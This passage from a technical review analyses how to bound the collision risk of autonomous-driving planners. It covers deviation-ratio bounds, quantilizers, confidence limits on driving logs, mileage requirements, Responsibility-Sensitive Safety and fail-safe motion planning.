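Li and colleagues' theorem on human supervision is also a per-step bound, but it uses a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon. At γ = 0.99, the weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the theorem in effect covers about 100 steps.

A short argument gives its core. At any step, the supervised car can fail in two ways. The human may be driving and choose an unsafe action, which has probability at most ε. Or the agent may choose an unsafe action and the human may let it through, which has probability at most κ. Adding these up over the discounted steps gives

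V ≤ (ε + κ) / (1 − γ)

With ε = κ = 0.0001, the bound on V is 0.02 for an effective horizon of 100 steps and 0.12 for 600.

The published proof is longer. It starts from the human's own risk and adds the expected harm from each action that the agent takes in the human's place. This produces a term that the short argument doesn't need, containing K′, the range of actions that the human tolerates. The proof's last line also changes ε to ε² in that term without justification. If ε were left unchanged, the same numbers with K′ = 1 would give a bound of 1.01 instead of 0.02.

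The paper defines κ as the size of the region of unsafe actions that the human tolerates, and the proof treats this size as an upper bound on a probability. This is a further problem, because an agent that always picks its action from that region fails at every step, however small the region is. The short argument avoids this by defining κ as the probability that the agent picks an unsafe action and the human allows it. That probability depends on the agent as well as the human, so a team can't measure it once and reuse it for every new planner.

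The experiments suggest that 0.0001 is optimistic. There were about 30 violations in 30,000 supervised steps, or 0.001 per step, so ε + κ was probably at least that high and the bound on V at least 0.1. For the agent on its own, there are only measurements and no bound. In tests in CARLA, a second driving simulator, an agent trained under supervision for 8,000 steps averaged 11.84 safety violations, while one trained without supervision for 500,000 steps averaged 80.84. Both reached their destination 35% of the time.

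### Limiting the ratio of action probabilities

Cloete and colleagues limit how much more likely the planner can make any action. Their method, SPoRt, starts from a base policy whose risk the team has measured. If no action in any situation is more than α times as likely under the planner as under the base policy, then over T steps

P(C_planner) ≤ α^T × P(C_base)

The idea of the proof fits in three steps:

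1. The probability of any complete course of events is a product. It contains the probability of the starting situation, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each response from the surroundings.
2. When the planner replaces the base policy, only the T action probabilities change, and each grows by a factor of at most α. No course of events can therefore become more than α^T times as likely.
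3. Adding up all the courses of events that contain a collision gives the bound.

Like the deviation count, this requires no behaviour model. The full theorem still holds if the probabilities of the responses change, as long as the combined probability of action and response grows by no more than α at each step.

The factor grows exponentially with the number of steps:

| α | Factor over 100 steps | Factor over 600 steps | Highest possible deviation rate over 600 steps |
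|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | about 390 | 99.7% |
| 1.1 | about 13,800 | about 7 × 10²⁴ | practically 100% |

The last column shows why the method suits planners that deviate often. With α = 1.01, the two policies can disagree on up to 1% of steps, and therefore in almost every 600-step episode, so a bound from counting deviations would be close to 1. But if the base policy collides once in a million episodes, the ratio bound is 0.00039. The ratio bound is this low because the planner can never take an action that the base policy would not take, and can make any other action only slightly more likely than the base policy does.

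This restriction is also the price. If the base policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the planner has to take it too, so the method needs a base policy that acts partly at random. SPoRt enforces the limit by projection. At each step, the software takes the action probabilities that the planner proposes and replaces them with the closest ones that respect α. Cloete and colleagues work this out for policies that draw each command from a bell curve. For a single command such as steering, the limit is

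(σ_base/σ_new) × exp( ½ (μ_new − μ_base)² / (σ_base² − σ_new²) ) ≤ α

where μ is the centre of each bell curve and σ its spread. The new curve has to be narrower than the old one, since otherwise extreme commands would become many times more likely. Solving the problem takes milliseconds.

The formula allows only small shifts when α is small. With α = 1.01, the planner can shift the centre by only about 1% of the base policy's spread. If the base policy's steering varies by one degree around its average, the planner can move that average by about a hundredth of a degree. A more random base policy allows larger shifts, but it also makes the car steer more randomly, which few passengers would want.

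Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They used about 10,000 runs to bound the base policy's risk of failure at 0.009. The planner's task was to reach the goal faster. To keep T small, they let the robot make decisions only a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum episode length from 100 steps to 21. They then ran 1,000 test episodes at each value of α.

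The theoretical bound rose from 0.009 at α = 1 to 1 at about α = 1.25. Over the same range, the upper limit calculated from the test episodes stayed at about 0.025. The two policies are identical at α = 1, but this limit is above 0.009 even there, partly because it was calculated from a tenth as many runs. At α = 1.12, the robot reached the goal only 2.1% sooner, while the theoretical bound was 0.1, a guarantee eleven times weaker than at α = 1.

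Larger values of α gave better performance but no guarantee. At α = 100, a planner trained with the projection was 14.3% faster, and its measured limit was still 0.025. A planner trained without regard for the hazard was 19.3% faster at the same α, but it failed far more often, and its average path crossed the hazard. Because both planners had the same limit on the ratio, α, the difference in safety came from their training.

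Deciding less often would help on the road as well. With one decision a second instead of ten, a one-minute episode has T = 60, and α = 1.01 gives a factor of only 1.8, but the car would react later. The software could also limit how many times the planner departs from the base policy. A step on which the planner copies the base policy contributes a factor of 1, so with at most ten departures per episode, each with α = 1.25, the total factor is at most 9.3 for any T.

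### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers (2016) applies the same limit to a single choice. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected usefulness, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a share q of the probability in a trusted base distribution, and picks among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so expected harm, on any measure that is never negative, is at most 1/q times its base value. With q = 0.1, a risk of one in a million rises to at most one in 100,000. The designer doesn't need to know the measure of harm, and a mistake in the ranking makes the choice less useful but doesn't break the bound.

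A quantilizer that chooses separately at each of 600 steps with q = 0.1 has a factor of 10⁶⁰⁰. If it instead chooses once per episode among complete driving policies, such as a thousand settings of a rule-based driver, the factor is 10 for an episode of any length. The base risk is then the average over all thousand settings, so a team would have to measure it with the settings drawn at random.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use a similar idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, the learner asks the demonstrator to act. If the set contains the true demonstrator, the learner never chooses an action itself with higher probability than the demonstrator would. Including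 the actions the demonstrator takes when asked, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as if the demonstrator had acted throughout.

If θ never exceeds one in a thousand, the factor over 600 steps is at most about 1.8. If the limit on θ is one in a hundred, the factor can reach about 390. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests to the demonstrator become rare over time. The bound includes a small extra term because the set of models contains the true demonstrator only with high probability. The method needs a demonstrator who can take over at any moment, which is hard to arrange in a moving car.

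### Designs that limit deviations

Some designs from 2026 restrict when a planner may deviate, or which deviations it may make. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) leave an existing driving network unchanged and add a correction that applies only when a gate is open. One new network estimates whether the original network will stay safe from the current situation. Another estimates whether the correction could bring the car back to a situation where the original network will stay safe. The gate opens when the first estimate is low and the second is high enough, and closes once the original network looks safe again. While the gate is closed, the car does exactly what the original network would do.

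Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe after any disturbance it can recover from. The proof assumes that the surroundings respond deterministically and that both estimates are exact. Neither assumption holds on real roads, so their measured driving results do not guarantee safety.

The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded urban driving. Editing the policy repaired 117 of these failures but caused 13 in scenarios that had been safe. Failures therefore fell from 244 to 140, a net reduction of 43%. The paper's headline figure of 48% leaves out the 13 new failures. Retraining the whole network on the same data repaired 111 failures but caused 593 in scenarios that had been safe, so confining the changes to a few situations greatly reduced the number of new failures.

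These results also show how the bounds compare in practice, with the original policy as the fallback and any failure in place of a collision:

| Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Fallback's failure rate plus deviation rate | 31.1% |
| Single count of scenarios with a fallback failure or a deviation | 19.3% |
| Fallback's failure rate plus deviation rate times h | 20.0% |
| Measured rate for the edited policy | 8.2% |

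The gate opened in 287 scenarios, and 98 of these ended in failure, so h was 34%. The harm-weighted bound is still slightly worse than the single count because it counts all 244 original failures against the edited policy, including those the edited policy prevented. The exact version of the formula counts only the 42 original failures in which the gate never opened, and adding the 98 gives the measured total of 140.

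In one scenario, a car approached a red light while another vehicle pulled out from the side. Under the original policy, the car braked and collided. The edited policy intervened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and the car accelerated past the other vehicle. Without the first or second intervention, the car crashed. But the other vehicle followed its recorded path in the simulation, so the result depends on the assumption that a real driver would not have reacted to the change in speed.

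*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) offers a guarantee for policy updates that doesn't depend on how often the new policy deviates. The method starts with a list of the actions that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. It then finds a range for each of the network's parameters such that the network avoids the listed actions whenever all its parameters are within their ranges. After each training update, the method moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

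In a situation with three safe actions and one unsafe one, the check requires the safe actions to have more than three quarters of the probability in total. At least one safe action then has more than a quarter and the unsafe action has less than a quarter, so a policy that always takes its most probable action takes a safe one.

The tests used small grid worlds. In one, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and then trained on a second layout. After ordinary retraining, it stayed out of the holes on the first layout in 10% of runs and never reached the goal. With a common method that discourages changes to important parameters, it stayed out of the holes in 60% of runs and reached the goal in 30%. With SafeAdapt, the figures were 100% and 90%. The agent solved the second layout in every run with all three methods.

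SafeAdapt's guarantee is a true and unusually strong bound, but it holds only for the original task, and only if there are finitely many situations and each has a safe action. To use it on a road, engineers would have to list every action that could lead to a collision at the next step, which would require knowing what other drivers might do.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that checks during driving whether to allow a deviation. Before each action, the software adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the future cost if the learner takes this action and a trusted policy drives from then on. If the total reaches a set budget, the trusted policy acts instead. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, and they report better safety and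 performance than competing methods in simulation and on real hardware. The proof requires a model of the surroundings with correct error margins. In traffic the surroundings include other drivers, so using this method on the road would again require a model of their behaviour.

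## How much driving does it take to establish the bound?

The bounds above assume that the deviation rate and the fallback's collision risk are known. In practice, a team has a log of n episodes, k of which are marked because the fallback collided or the planner deviated. The team must use these counts to calculate an upper limit on the underlying rate, and that limit depends heavily on how much the cars have driven.

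### From a count to an upper limit

The simplest case is a log with no marked episodes. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of such a clean log is (1 − p)^n. The team finds the rate at which a clean log would be only 5% likely and rules out everything above it:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05 = 2.996, rounded up. With 3,000 clean episodes, the limit is 0.001. If the true rate were 0.001 or higher, at least 95% of logs of this length would contain a marked episode, so a team that follows the rule makes a false claim at most 5% of the time.

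Raising the confidence level takes much less extra driving than lowering the limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and for an error probability of one in a million it becomes 13.8. A log 4.6 times as long therefore reduces the chance of a false claim from 5% to one in a million. At a fixed confidence level, a limit a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many episodes.

If the log does contain marked episodes, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson limit. It is the highest rate at which k or fewer marked episodes would still have a 5% probability, and it solves

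Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. For small rates, the solution is close to a constant divided by n. The constant is 4.7 for one marked episode, 6.3 for two, 10.5 for five and 17.0 for ten. Two marked episodes in 10,000 thus give a limit of 0.00063, about three times the observed rate. With the 40 deviations of the earlier example, the limit was only 30% above the observed rate, so more driving would have gained the team very little.

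Cloete and colleagues reach the same limits through the scenario approach, a method from control engineering that derives guarantees from sampled cases. If none of N recorded trajectories violates the safety condition, then

β = (1 − ε)^N

where ε is the limit on the risk and β is the probability that the procedure yields a false limit. This is the zero-event rule in different letters. The team records N trajectories, chooses β and solves for ε. With N = 10,000, a β of 0.05 gives ε = 0.0003, and a β of one in a million gives ε = 0.0014. If some trajectories violate the condition, the formula becomes the Clopper-Pearson sum.

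### Episodes, miles and human drivers

The table assumes one-minute episodes at 30 miles an hour and 95% confidence.

| Limit per episode | Episodes needed if none is marked | If one is marked | If ten are marked | Miles if none is marked | The limit as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 17,000 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 miles |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 17 million | 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 miles |
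| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 1.7 billion | 150 million | 1 in 50 million miles |

Cheng and colleagues' 10⁻⁸ target applies to ten seconds of driving, so it is less demanding than the bottom row. It requires 25 million clean miles.

Official counts of all crashes, including minor ones, are hard to find for recent years. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013, or about one every 526,000 miles. The middle row of the table therefore roughly matches human driving. Many crashes go unreported, and adding an estimate of these raises the rate to 382 per 100 million miles, close to the 406 implied by TechSpot's more recent figure.

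Deaths are far rarer. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, or one per 91 million miles. Even the bottom row would not show that a planner kills fewer people than human drivers do, unless the team counted fatal collisions separately.

### The argument against proof by mileage

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 2025 death rate gives almost the same requirement, 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) reports a rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of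 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million miles.

A record without deaths is also the most favourable case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. If the cars were 20% safer than people, the fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If they were only 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

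Bounding the rate of reported crashes takes far fewer miles. It takes 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, and 65 million miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries, but that comparing crash rates looked possible, though it might take years.

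Fleets have since outgrown that assumption. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than four times the 65 million. But a record that large comes mostly from past software, and a team about to release an update needs to know the update's collision risk.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, objected in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* both to the distance required and to the need to drive it again after every update. They first proved that if a car has an accident with probability p per episode, a sample of 1/p episodes contains no accidents with probability at least e⁻², or 13.5%. (For small p, the probability is about 37%.) A test of that length often can't distinguish the car from one that never has accidents.

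Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the human risk of a fatal accident as one in a million per hour and put the necessary distance at 30 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure was nine times as high for two reasons. First, at 30 miles an hour, a risk of one in a million per hour is three times the real death rate per mile. Second, showing with 95% confidence that the risk per episode is below p takes 3/p episodes, rather than 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, so their target was 30 billion miles. They argued that testing would have to start again if even one line of the planning code changed, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new kind of failure.

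They did not apply this argument to perception. Engineers can test a new object detector on old recordings because the detector's output has little effect on how the street looks. But a planner's choices affect what other drivers do next, so a recording can't show how a different planner would have performed.

A simulator doesn't solve the problem either. Even if it reproduces the old planner's accident rate almost perfectly, it could be wrong about the new planner's. Suppose the new planner very occasionally makes a strange movement that confuses people. If the old planner never made that movement, nobody has checked whether the simulated drivers respond to it realistically.

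### Replaying one log against many planners

Counting deviations avoids part of this problem. We can tell from a recording whether a new planner would have deviated, because the recorded drive and the new planner's drive would be identical up to the first deviation.

For example, suppose the last release has driven 3 million one-minute episodes and collided in two, which gives it a limit of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. The team replays the log with an update, which deviates in three other episodes. Five episodes are now marked, so the update's limit is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. Collecting the log took 50,000 hours of driving, but 1,000 computers running at normal speed can replay it in 50 hours for this update and again for the next.

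Replay also helps with drift over successive releases, because a team can replay the twentieth release directly on the first release's log instead of adding up the deviation rates from the nineteen release-by-release comparisons. The direct comparison never gives a higher rate than that sum, and it gives a lower one if several updates changed the same episodes or a later update reversed an earlier one.

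Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also criticised the use of disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver takes over. Disengagements are easier to count than accidents because they are more frequent, but the relation between near-accidents and accidents may not hold in rare, difficult cases. Deviations are also more frequent than accidents, but the bound doesn't need a stable ratio between deviations and collisions because it treats every deviation as a collision. Their other criticism, that a team can collect a good record by driving on empty roads, applies equally to both measures.

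Reusing a log saves the most driving when the update is small. If an update changes the car's behaviour in 1% of episodes, its bound is about 1%, no matter how long the log is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are still right that a tight bound for such an update requires new driving, unless the team has other evidence about what happens after a deviation. Someone also has to drive the original 3 million episodes. The recordings must contain everything the new planner uses as input, so a log from cars with older cameras may be useless after a hardware change. Traffic may also have changed since the recording.

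### When the confidence level is wrong

All the limits above assume that the team fixed the planner and the log length in advance, and that the episodes are independent. Ordinary engineering practice can easily break these assumptions.

Independence between episodes is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose a planner deviates in every minute of fog and at no other time, and fog covers one trip in 100. The true deviation rate is then 1%. A team records 100 half-hour trips and cuts them into 3,000 one-minute episodes. If none of the trips is foggy, the team sees no deviations and claims a rate below 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. The chance of this happening is 37%, although the procedure was supposed to fail at most 5% of the time.

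The log contains 3,000 minutes but only 100 independent observations. The team therefore uses clustered sampling, selecting whole trips at random and counting a trip once if any of its minutes is marked. If none of the 100 trips is marked, the upper limit on the share of marked trips is about 3%. Since the trips are equally long, the same limit applies to the share of marked minutes. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team needs 3,000 separate trips with none marked.

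Survey statisticians often use a milder correction, dividing the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per cluster and ρ measures how similar the episodes within a cluster are. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 episodes count as about 770. But a log with no marked episodes gives no way to estimate ρ for the marked event, so counting whole clusters is safer.

Sometimes the cluster should be the site or the day rather than the trip. If ten cars pass through the same roadworks on the same morning, their trips share whatever is unusual about the roadworks. Similarly, 10,000 passes through one junction are good evidence about that junction but very weak evidence about the others in the city.

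Checking the data repeatedly causes a different error. Suppose a team needs a limit of 0.001 and keeps driving until the data support it. It succeeds after about 3,000 episodes if none is marked, 4,750 if one is, 6,300 if two are and 7,760 if three are. If the true rate is exactly 0.001, each check alone has a 5% chance of producing a false claim. A team that stops at the first successful check has about an 11% chance across these four, and the chance rises with each additional check.

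A bound that is valid at every stopping time removes this error. One way to construct it is with a running score:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each clean episode, the team multiplies it by 0.9998/0.999, which is slightly more than 1.
3. After each marked episode, the team multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2.
4. The team may claim a rate below 0.001 as soon as the score reaches 20.

The score compares how well two rates, 0.0002 and 0.001, fit the log. If the true rate is 0.001 or higher, the score doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check after every episode and stop whenever it likes, but it needs roughly a quarter more driving than the ordinary limits require: about 3,740 episodes if none is marked, 5,750 if one is and 7,770 if two are.

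Selecting among candidates makes the bound least reliable when replay takes so little compute that many planners can be tested. Suppose 20 planners all have a true collision rate of 0.001 per episode, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test meant to show a lower rate. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates, so each of the 20 planners has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. This doubles the number of collision-free episodes each planner needs, from 3,000 to 6,000. For 1,000 candidates, the number rises to about 9,900. The correction holds even if the results are strongly related, as they will be when all the planners run on the same log.

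Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, apply it to a mobile robot. A neural network predicts which positions still allow the robot to reach a safe area, and a threshold sets how cautious that prediction is. They tested 41 thresholds with 15,000 fresh samples each. The correction required each threshold to pass at an error level of one in 41 million, and 22 did. The correction raised the number of clean samples required by only about 27%.

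The racing planner in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* accounts for up to 64 tests each time it replans. A candidate with no failures in 1,000 simulated runs therefore gets a bound of 0.713%, compared with 0.3% for a single test. The theorem also requires the planner to construct its candidates without using the verification runs.

That last requirement is the one a development team is most likely to break. When engineers replay a log, study the deviations and fix them, they fit the planner to that log, and the next count on it will be low partly for that reason. No simple correction for 20 candidates covers this, because the engineers choose each candidate after studying the previous one's results.

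The cleanest remedy is a final test on fresh trips that nobody has used in development. If that is too expensive, the team can lock away part of the log and let the engineers learn only whether a candidate passed. As long as every answer is "fail", the engineers could in principle have written down the whole series of candidates in advance, so the Bonferroni correction works again. A locked log of 6 million clean episodes is enough for up to 20 attempts at a limit of 10⁻⁶, ending at the first pass. A team that uses fresh logs must still count its attempts, because if it keeps collecting new logs until one gives a pass, it will eventually get a false pass.

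### What the probability refers to

A correct limit can mislead readers who apply it to the wrong event. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray checked their robot's recovery manoeuvre in 4,000 simulated runs, randomly varying the map, which had three to eleven obstacles, the starting position within the certified region, and the disturbances. Two runs failed because the robot had not reached the safe area after eight seconds, and none ended in a collision. The Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.48% is based on those two failures, so it is not an estimate of collision risk alone.

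They calculated this limit at an error level of one in a million. At the usual 95% confidence, the same two failures would give 0.16%, so comparing such limits requires checking the confidence level. The 0.48% applies to one recovery manoeuvre on a map from the same generator. The obstacles stand still, so the result provides no evidence about traffic, where a recovery manoeuvre may cause another driver to swerve.

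*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* bounds the risk of each replanning step separately, not of a sequence of steps together. In its racing simulation, a lap took 76.4 seconds. If the car replanned every 0.3 seconds, the length of the shortest manoeuvre in one of the tests, a lap would contain about 255 steps. Adding up 255 bounds of 0.713% gives more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a lap risk of at most 1% this way, with 95% confidence for the whole lap, the planner would need about 320,000 clean simulated runs per candidate instead of 1,000.

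The same tests illustrate how little a loose bound guarantees. With a permitted failure probability of 5%, the planner accepted a manoeuvre that had failed in 22 of 1,000 verification runs, which put the upper bound on its failure probability at 4.08%. When the simulated car drove the manoeuvre, it exceeded its tyre-force limits within eight seconds. One such failure is consistent with the bound, which allows for occasional failures.

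A deviation count doesn't require adding up steps, because a single mark covers everything that happens in an episode. If the team wants a guarantee for a whole trip, it can make the trip the episode, but this requires a lot of driving. At 15 miles a trip, limiting the rate to one marked trip in a million takes 3 million trips without a mark, or 45 million miles.

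## How can the fallback policy itself be shown to be safe?

Every bound of this kind includes the fallback's own collision risk, so the bound can never fall below that risk. A team can establish the fallback's risk by letting it drive, counting the collisions and applying the confidence limits already described, or it can prove from assumptions that the fallback won't collide.

A driving record reflects every cause of collision. If the last release has driven 3 million episodes, those episodes include drunk drivers, worn brakes and sensor faults about as often as they occur on the road, and the engineers don't need to model any of them. But the record is evidence only about similar traffic. It also has to come from a policy that can drive whole trips, which rules out a pure emergency manoeuvre such as braking to a halt.

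A proof needs no mileage and extends to situations that nobody has recorded. The uncertainty moves into its assumptions instead. If the fallback can collide only when an assumption fails, then

P(C_fallback) ≤ P(an assumption fails)

and the team still has to estimate the right-hand side. How hard that is depends on what the assumptions say about other people.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

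Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. RSS turns the legal duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, into formulas that software can check. No driver can guarantee safety in every situation. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and a rule against being in that position would keep the car parked. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and that compensates for reasonable mistakes by others.

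It formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another. The first rule requires a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers if it accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes as gently as the rule permits. The last term is the distance the front car covers if it brakes at b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

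For example, in the simulations in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, the car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², other vehicles brake at up to 8 m/s², and the planner takes 0.2 seconds to respond. With these limits, if both cars travel at 15 m/s (34 miles an hour), the rear car needs 3.0 + 0.06 + 24.3 = 27.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 14.1, so the minimum gap is 13.3 metres. With a response time of one second, it would be 34.8 metres.

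When the gap falls below the minimum, the car has to make what RSS calls a proper response:

1. During the response time ρ, the car may do anything except accelerate by more than a.
2. After that, it brakes at b_min or harder until the gap is large enough again.
3. If it comes to a halt and the gap is still too short, it stays where it is.

The proof that such a car never hits the one in front is by induction over time. The car starts with a sufficient gap. Before any collision, the gap must shrink to d_min, which is just long enough for the proper response to prevent the collision. The car then either regains a sufficient gap or stops without touching the car ahead, and the same argument applies from there.

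When several vehicles are nearby, the car works out the proper response to each one separately. Each response sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the car follows the strictest one. RSS never requires a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because that could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front.

Similar formulas cover oncoming cars and cars side by side. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone on a multi-lane road responds properly, there are no collisions, and they extend the definitions to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. If a collision does happen, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible, and in that sense a car that complies with RSS does not cause crashes.

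### What the limits assume about other drivers

b_max is an assumption about the driver in front. The table shows how the minimum gap changes with b_max when both cars travel at the same speed and the other values stay as above.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap at 15 m/s | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8.6 m | 24.7 m |
| 8 m/s² | 13.3 m | 43.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 16.1 m | 54.7 m |
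| No limit (it stops dead) | 27.4 m | 99.7 m |

Suppose a car follows at exactly 13.3 metres, the distance required if the driver ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and that driver brakes at 10 m/s². If the car behind uses all the leeway that RSS allows, it hits the car ahead at about 5 m/s, or 12 miles an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in such a case. They want regulators to choose the values, because a high limit makes driving extremely defensive and a low one leaves more real situations outside the proof.

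Tyres limit how hard the car in front can brake, so a team can set b_max near the physical limit without modelling how its driver behaves. At 15 m/s, this assumption adds only a few metres to the following distance. The main exception is a car that crashes into something and stops almost instantly, as in the last row of the table.

Other parts of RSS depend on what people choose to do. The safe distance between two oncoming cars assumes that both drivers notice the danger within the response time and then brake, though no physical law forces the other driver to do so. The safe sideways distance likewise assumes that a neighbour who drifts across will correct course in time.

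The fifth rule contains a forecast. When another driver fails to respond properly, the car has to look for an evasive manoeuvre, and it tests each candidate against what the RSS paper calls a naive prediction, in which the other car keeps its present acceleration or braking and, if it brakes to a stop, stays still. This is a very simple behaviour model, and the car uses it when another driver is already behaving unexpectedly.

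### Whether this counts as provable safety

People who work on formal guarantees disagree about whether such a theorem deserves the name "provable safety". Supporters point out that we call careful human drivers safe, even though a drunk driver may still hit them. A guarantee can only cover one participant's conduct, since a car that guaranteed no harm would have to control everyone else on the road. Supporters also see RSS as one layer among several. Engineers can verify the low-level software, measure how often sensors and brakes fail, and place a simple checking program between a learned planner and the controls. The checker blocks commands that break the rules, so nobody has to prove anything about the planner's neural network.

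Critics reply that the theorem describes a simplified world and that the hard part is applying it to real roads. The road may be too icy for the car to brake at b_min, or the software may misidentify the lanes. If the assumed limits on how pedestrians move are wrong, a car could satisfy every definition and still drive recklessly near them. The car also has to recognise what is in front of it, and no known method guarantees this for objects unlike those in its training data. Critics also expect the checking program either to forbid so much that the car can hardly drive or to allow actions that nobody has proved safe.

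They also doubt that formulas can settle who caused a crash. If a car skids on oil from an overturned lorry and crashes, the lorry driver, the car's software and the road authority might each have been able to prevent the crash.

Much of the disagreement is over whether the safety claim covers every accident a compliant car has or only those it causes. A compliant car can have an accident even when its sensors work, because other drivers can still hit it. The claim that it causes accidents only when its sensors fail is much closer to the theorem, but still leaves out ice and misread lanes. Both camps find some agreement in the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", where the assumptions are listed and progress is measured by how much the list shrinks.

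The coupling argument works for any event, so a team can apply the deviation bound just to collisions that the car causes. If a proof shows that the fallback causes none while its assumptions hold, the planner's risk of causing a collision is at most the deviation rate plus the probability that an assumption fails. This bound leaves out collisions that others cause, which can also hurt passengers, so the team still needs a driving record to bound the total risk.

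### A safe stop after every step

RSS sets rules for individual moments. A related approach, fail-safe planning, checks complete trajectories and always keeps an emergency plan ready. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, built a layer that can sit around any planner, including a learned one. In each planning cycle, it does the following:

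1. It takes the trajectory that the planner intends to drive.
2. It computes every position that other road users could legally reach over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car could still brake or swerve clear of all those positions.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
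5. It lets the car drive the first part of the intended trajectory only if it has found a fail-safe trajectory to go with it.

The safety argument is again an induction, showing that the car has a safe way to finish at every step. The car starts at a standstill and sets off only if the layer can verify the first plan. From then on, it is always driving a plan with a fail-safe ending. If the layer can verify the next plan, the car switches to it. If not, the car continues with the old plan, including its fail-safe ending, which the layer has already checked.

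The induction is only as good as its premises:

- Other road users stay within the assumed physical limits and traffic rules. In the published tests, pedestrians moved at no more than 2 m/s, which is slower than a jogger.
- Drivers behind keep their distance. The layer ignores following traffic in the car's own lane, so the fail-safe plan may be to brake hard in front of a tailgater.
- The sensors detect each obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view.
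- The car can follow the trajectory that the layer has planned.
- The final state remains safe for as long as the car stays in it.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own method also assumes legal behaviour. Its prediction can adjust to an individual who misbehaves, but if a collision still happens, they promise a verifiable argument that someone else broke the rules. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this standard "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others lawfully do.

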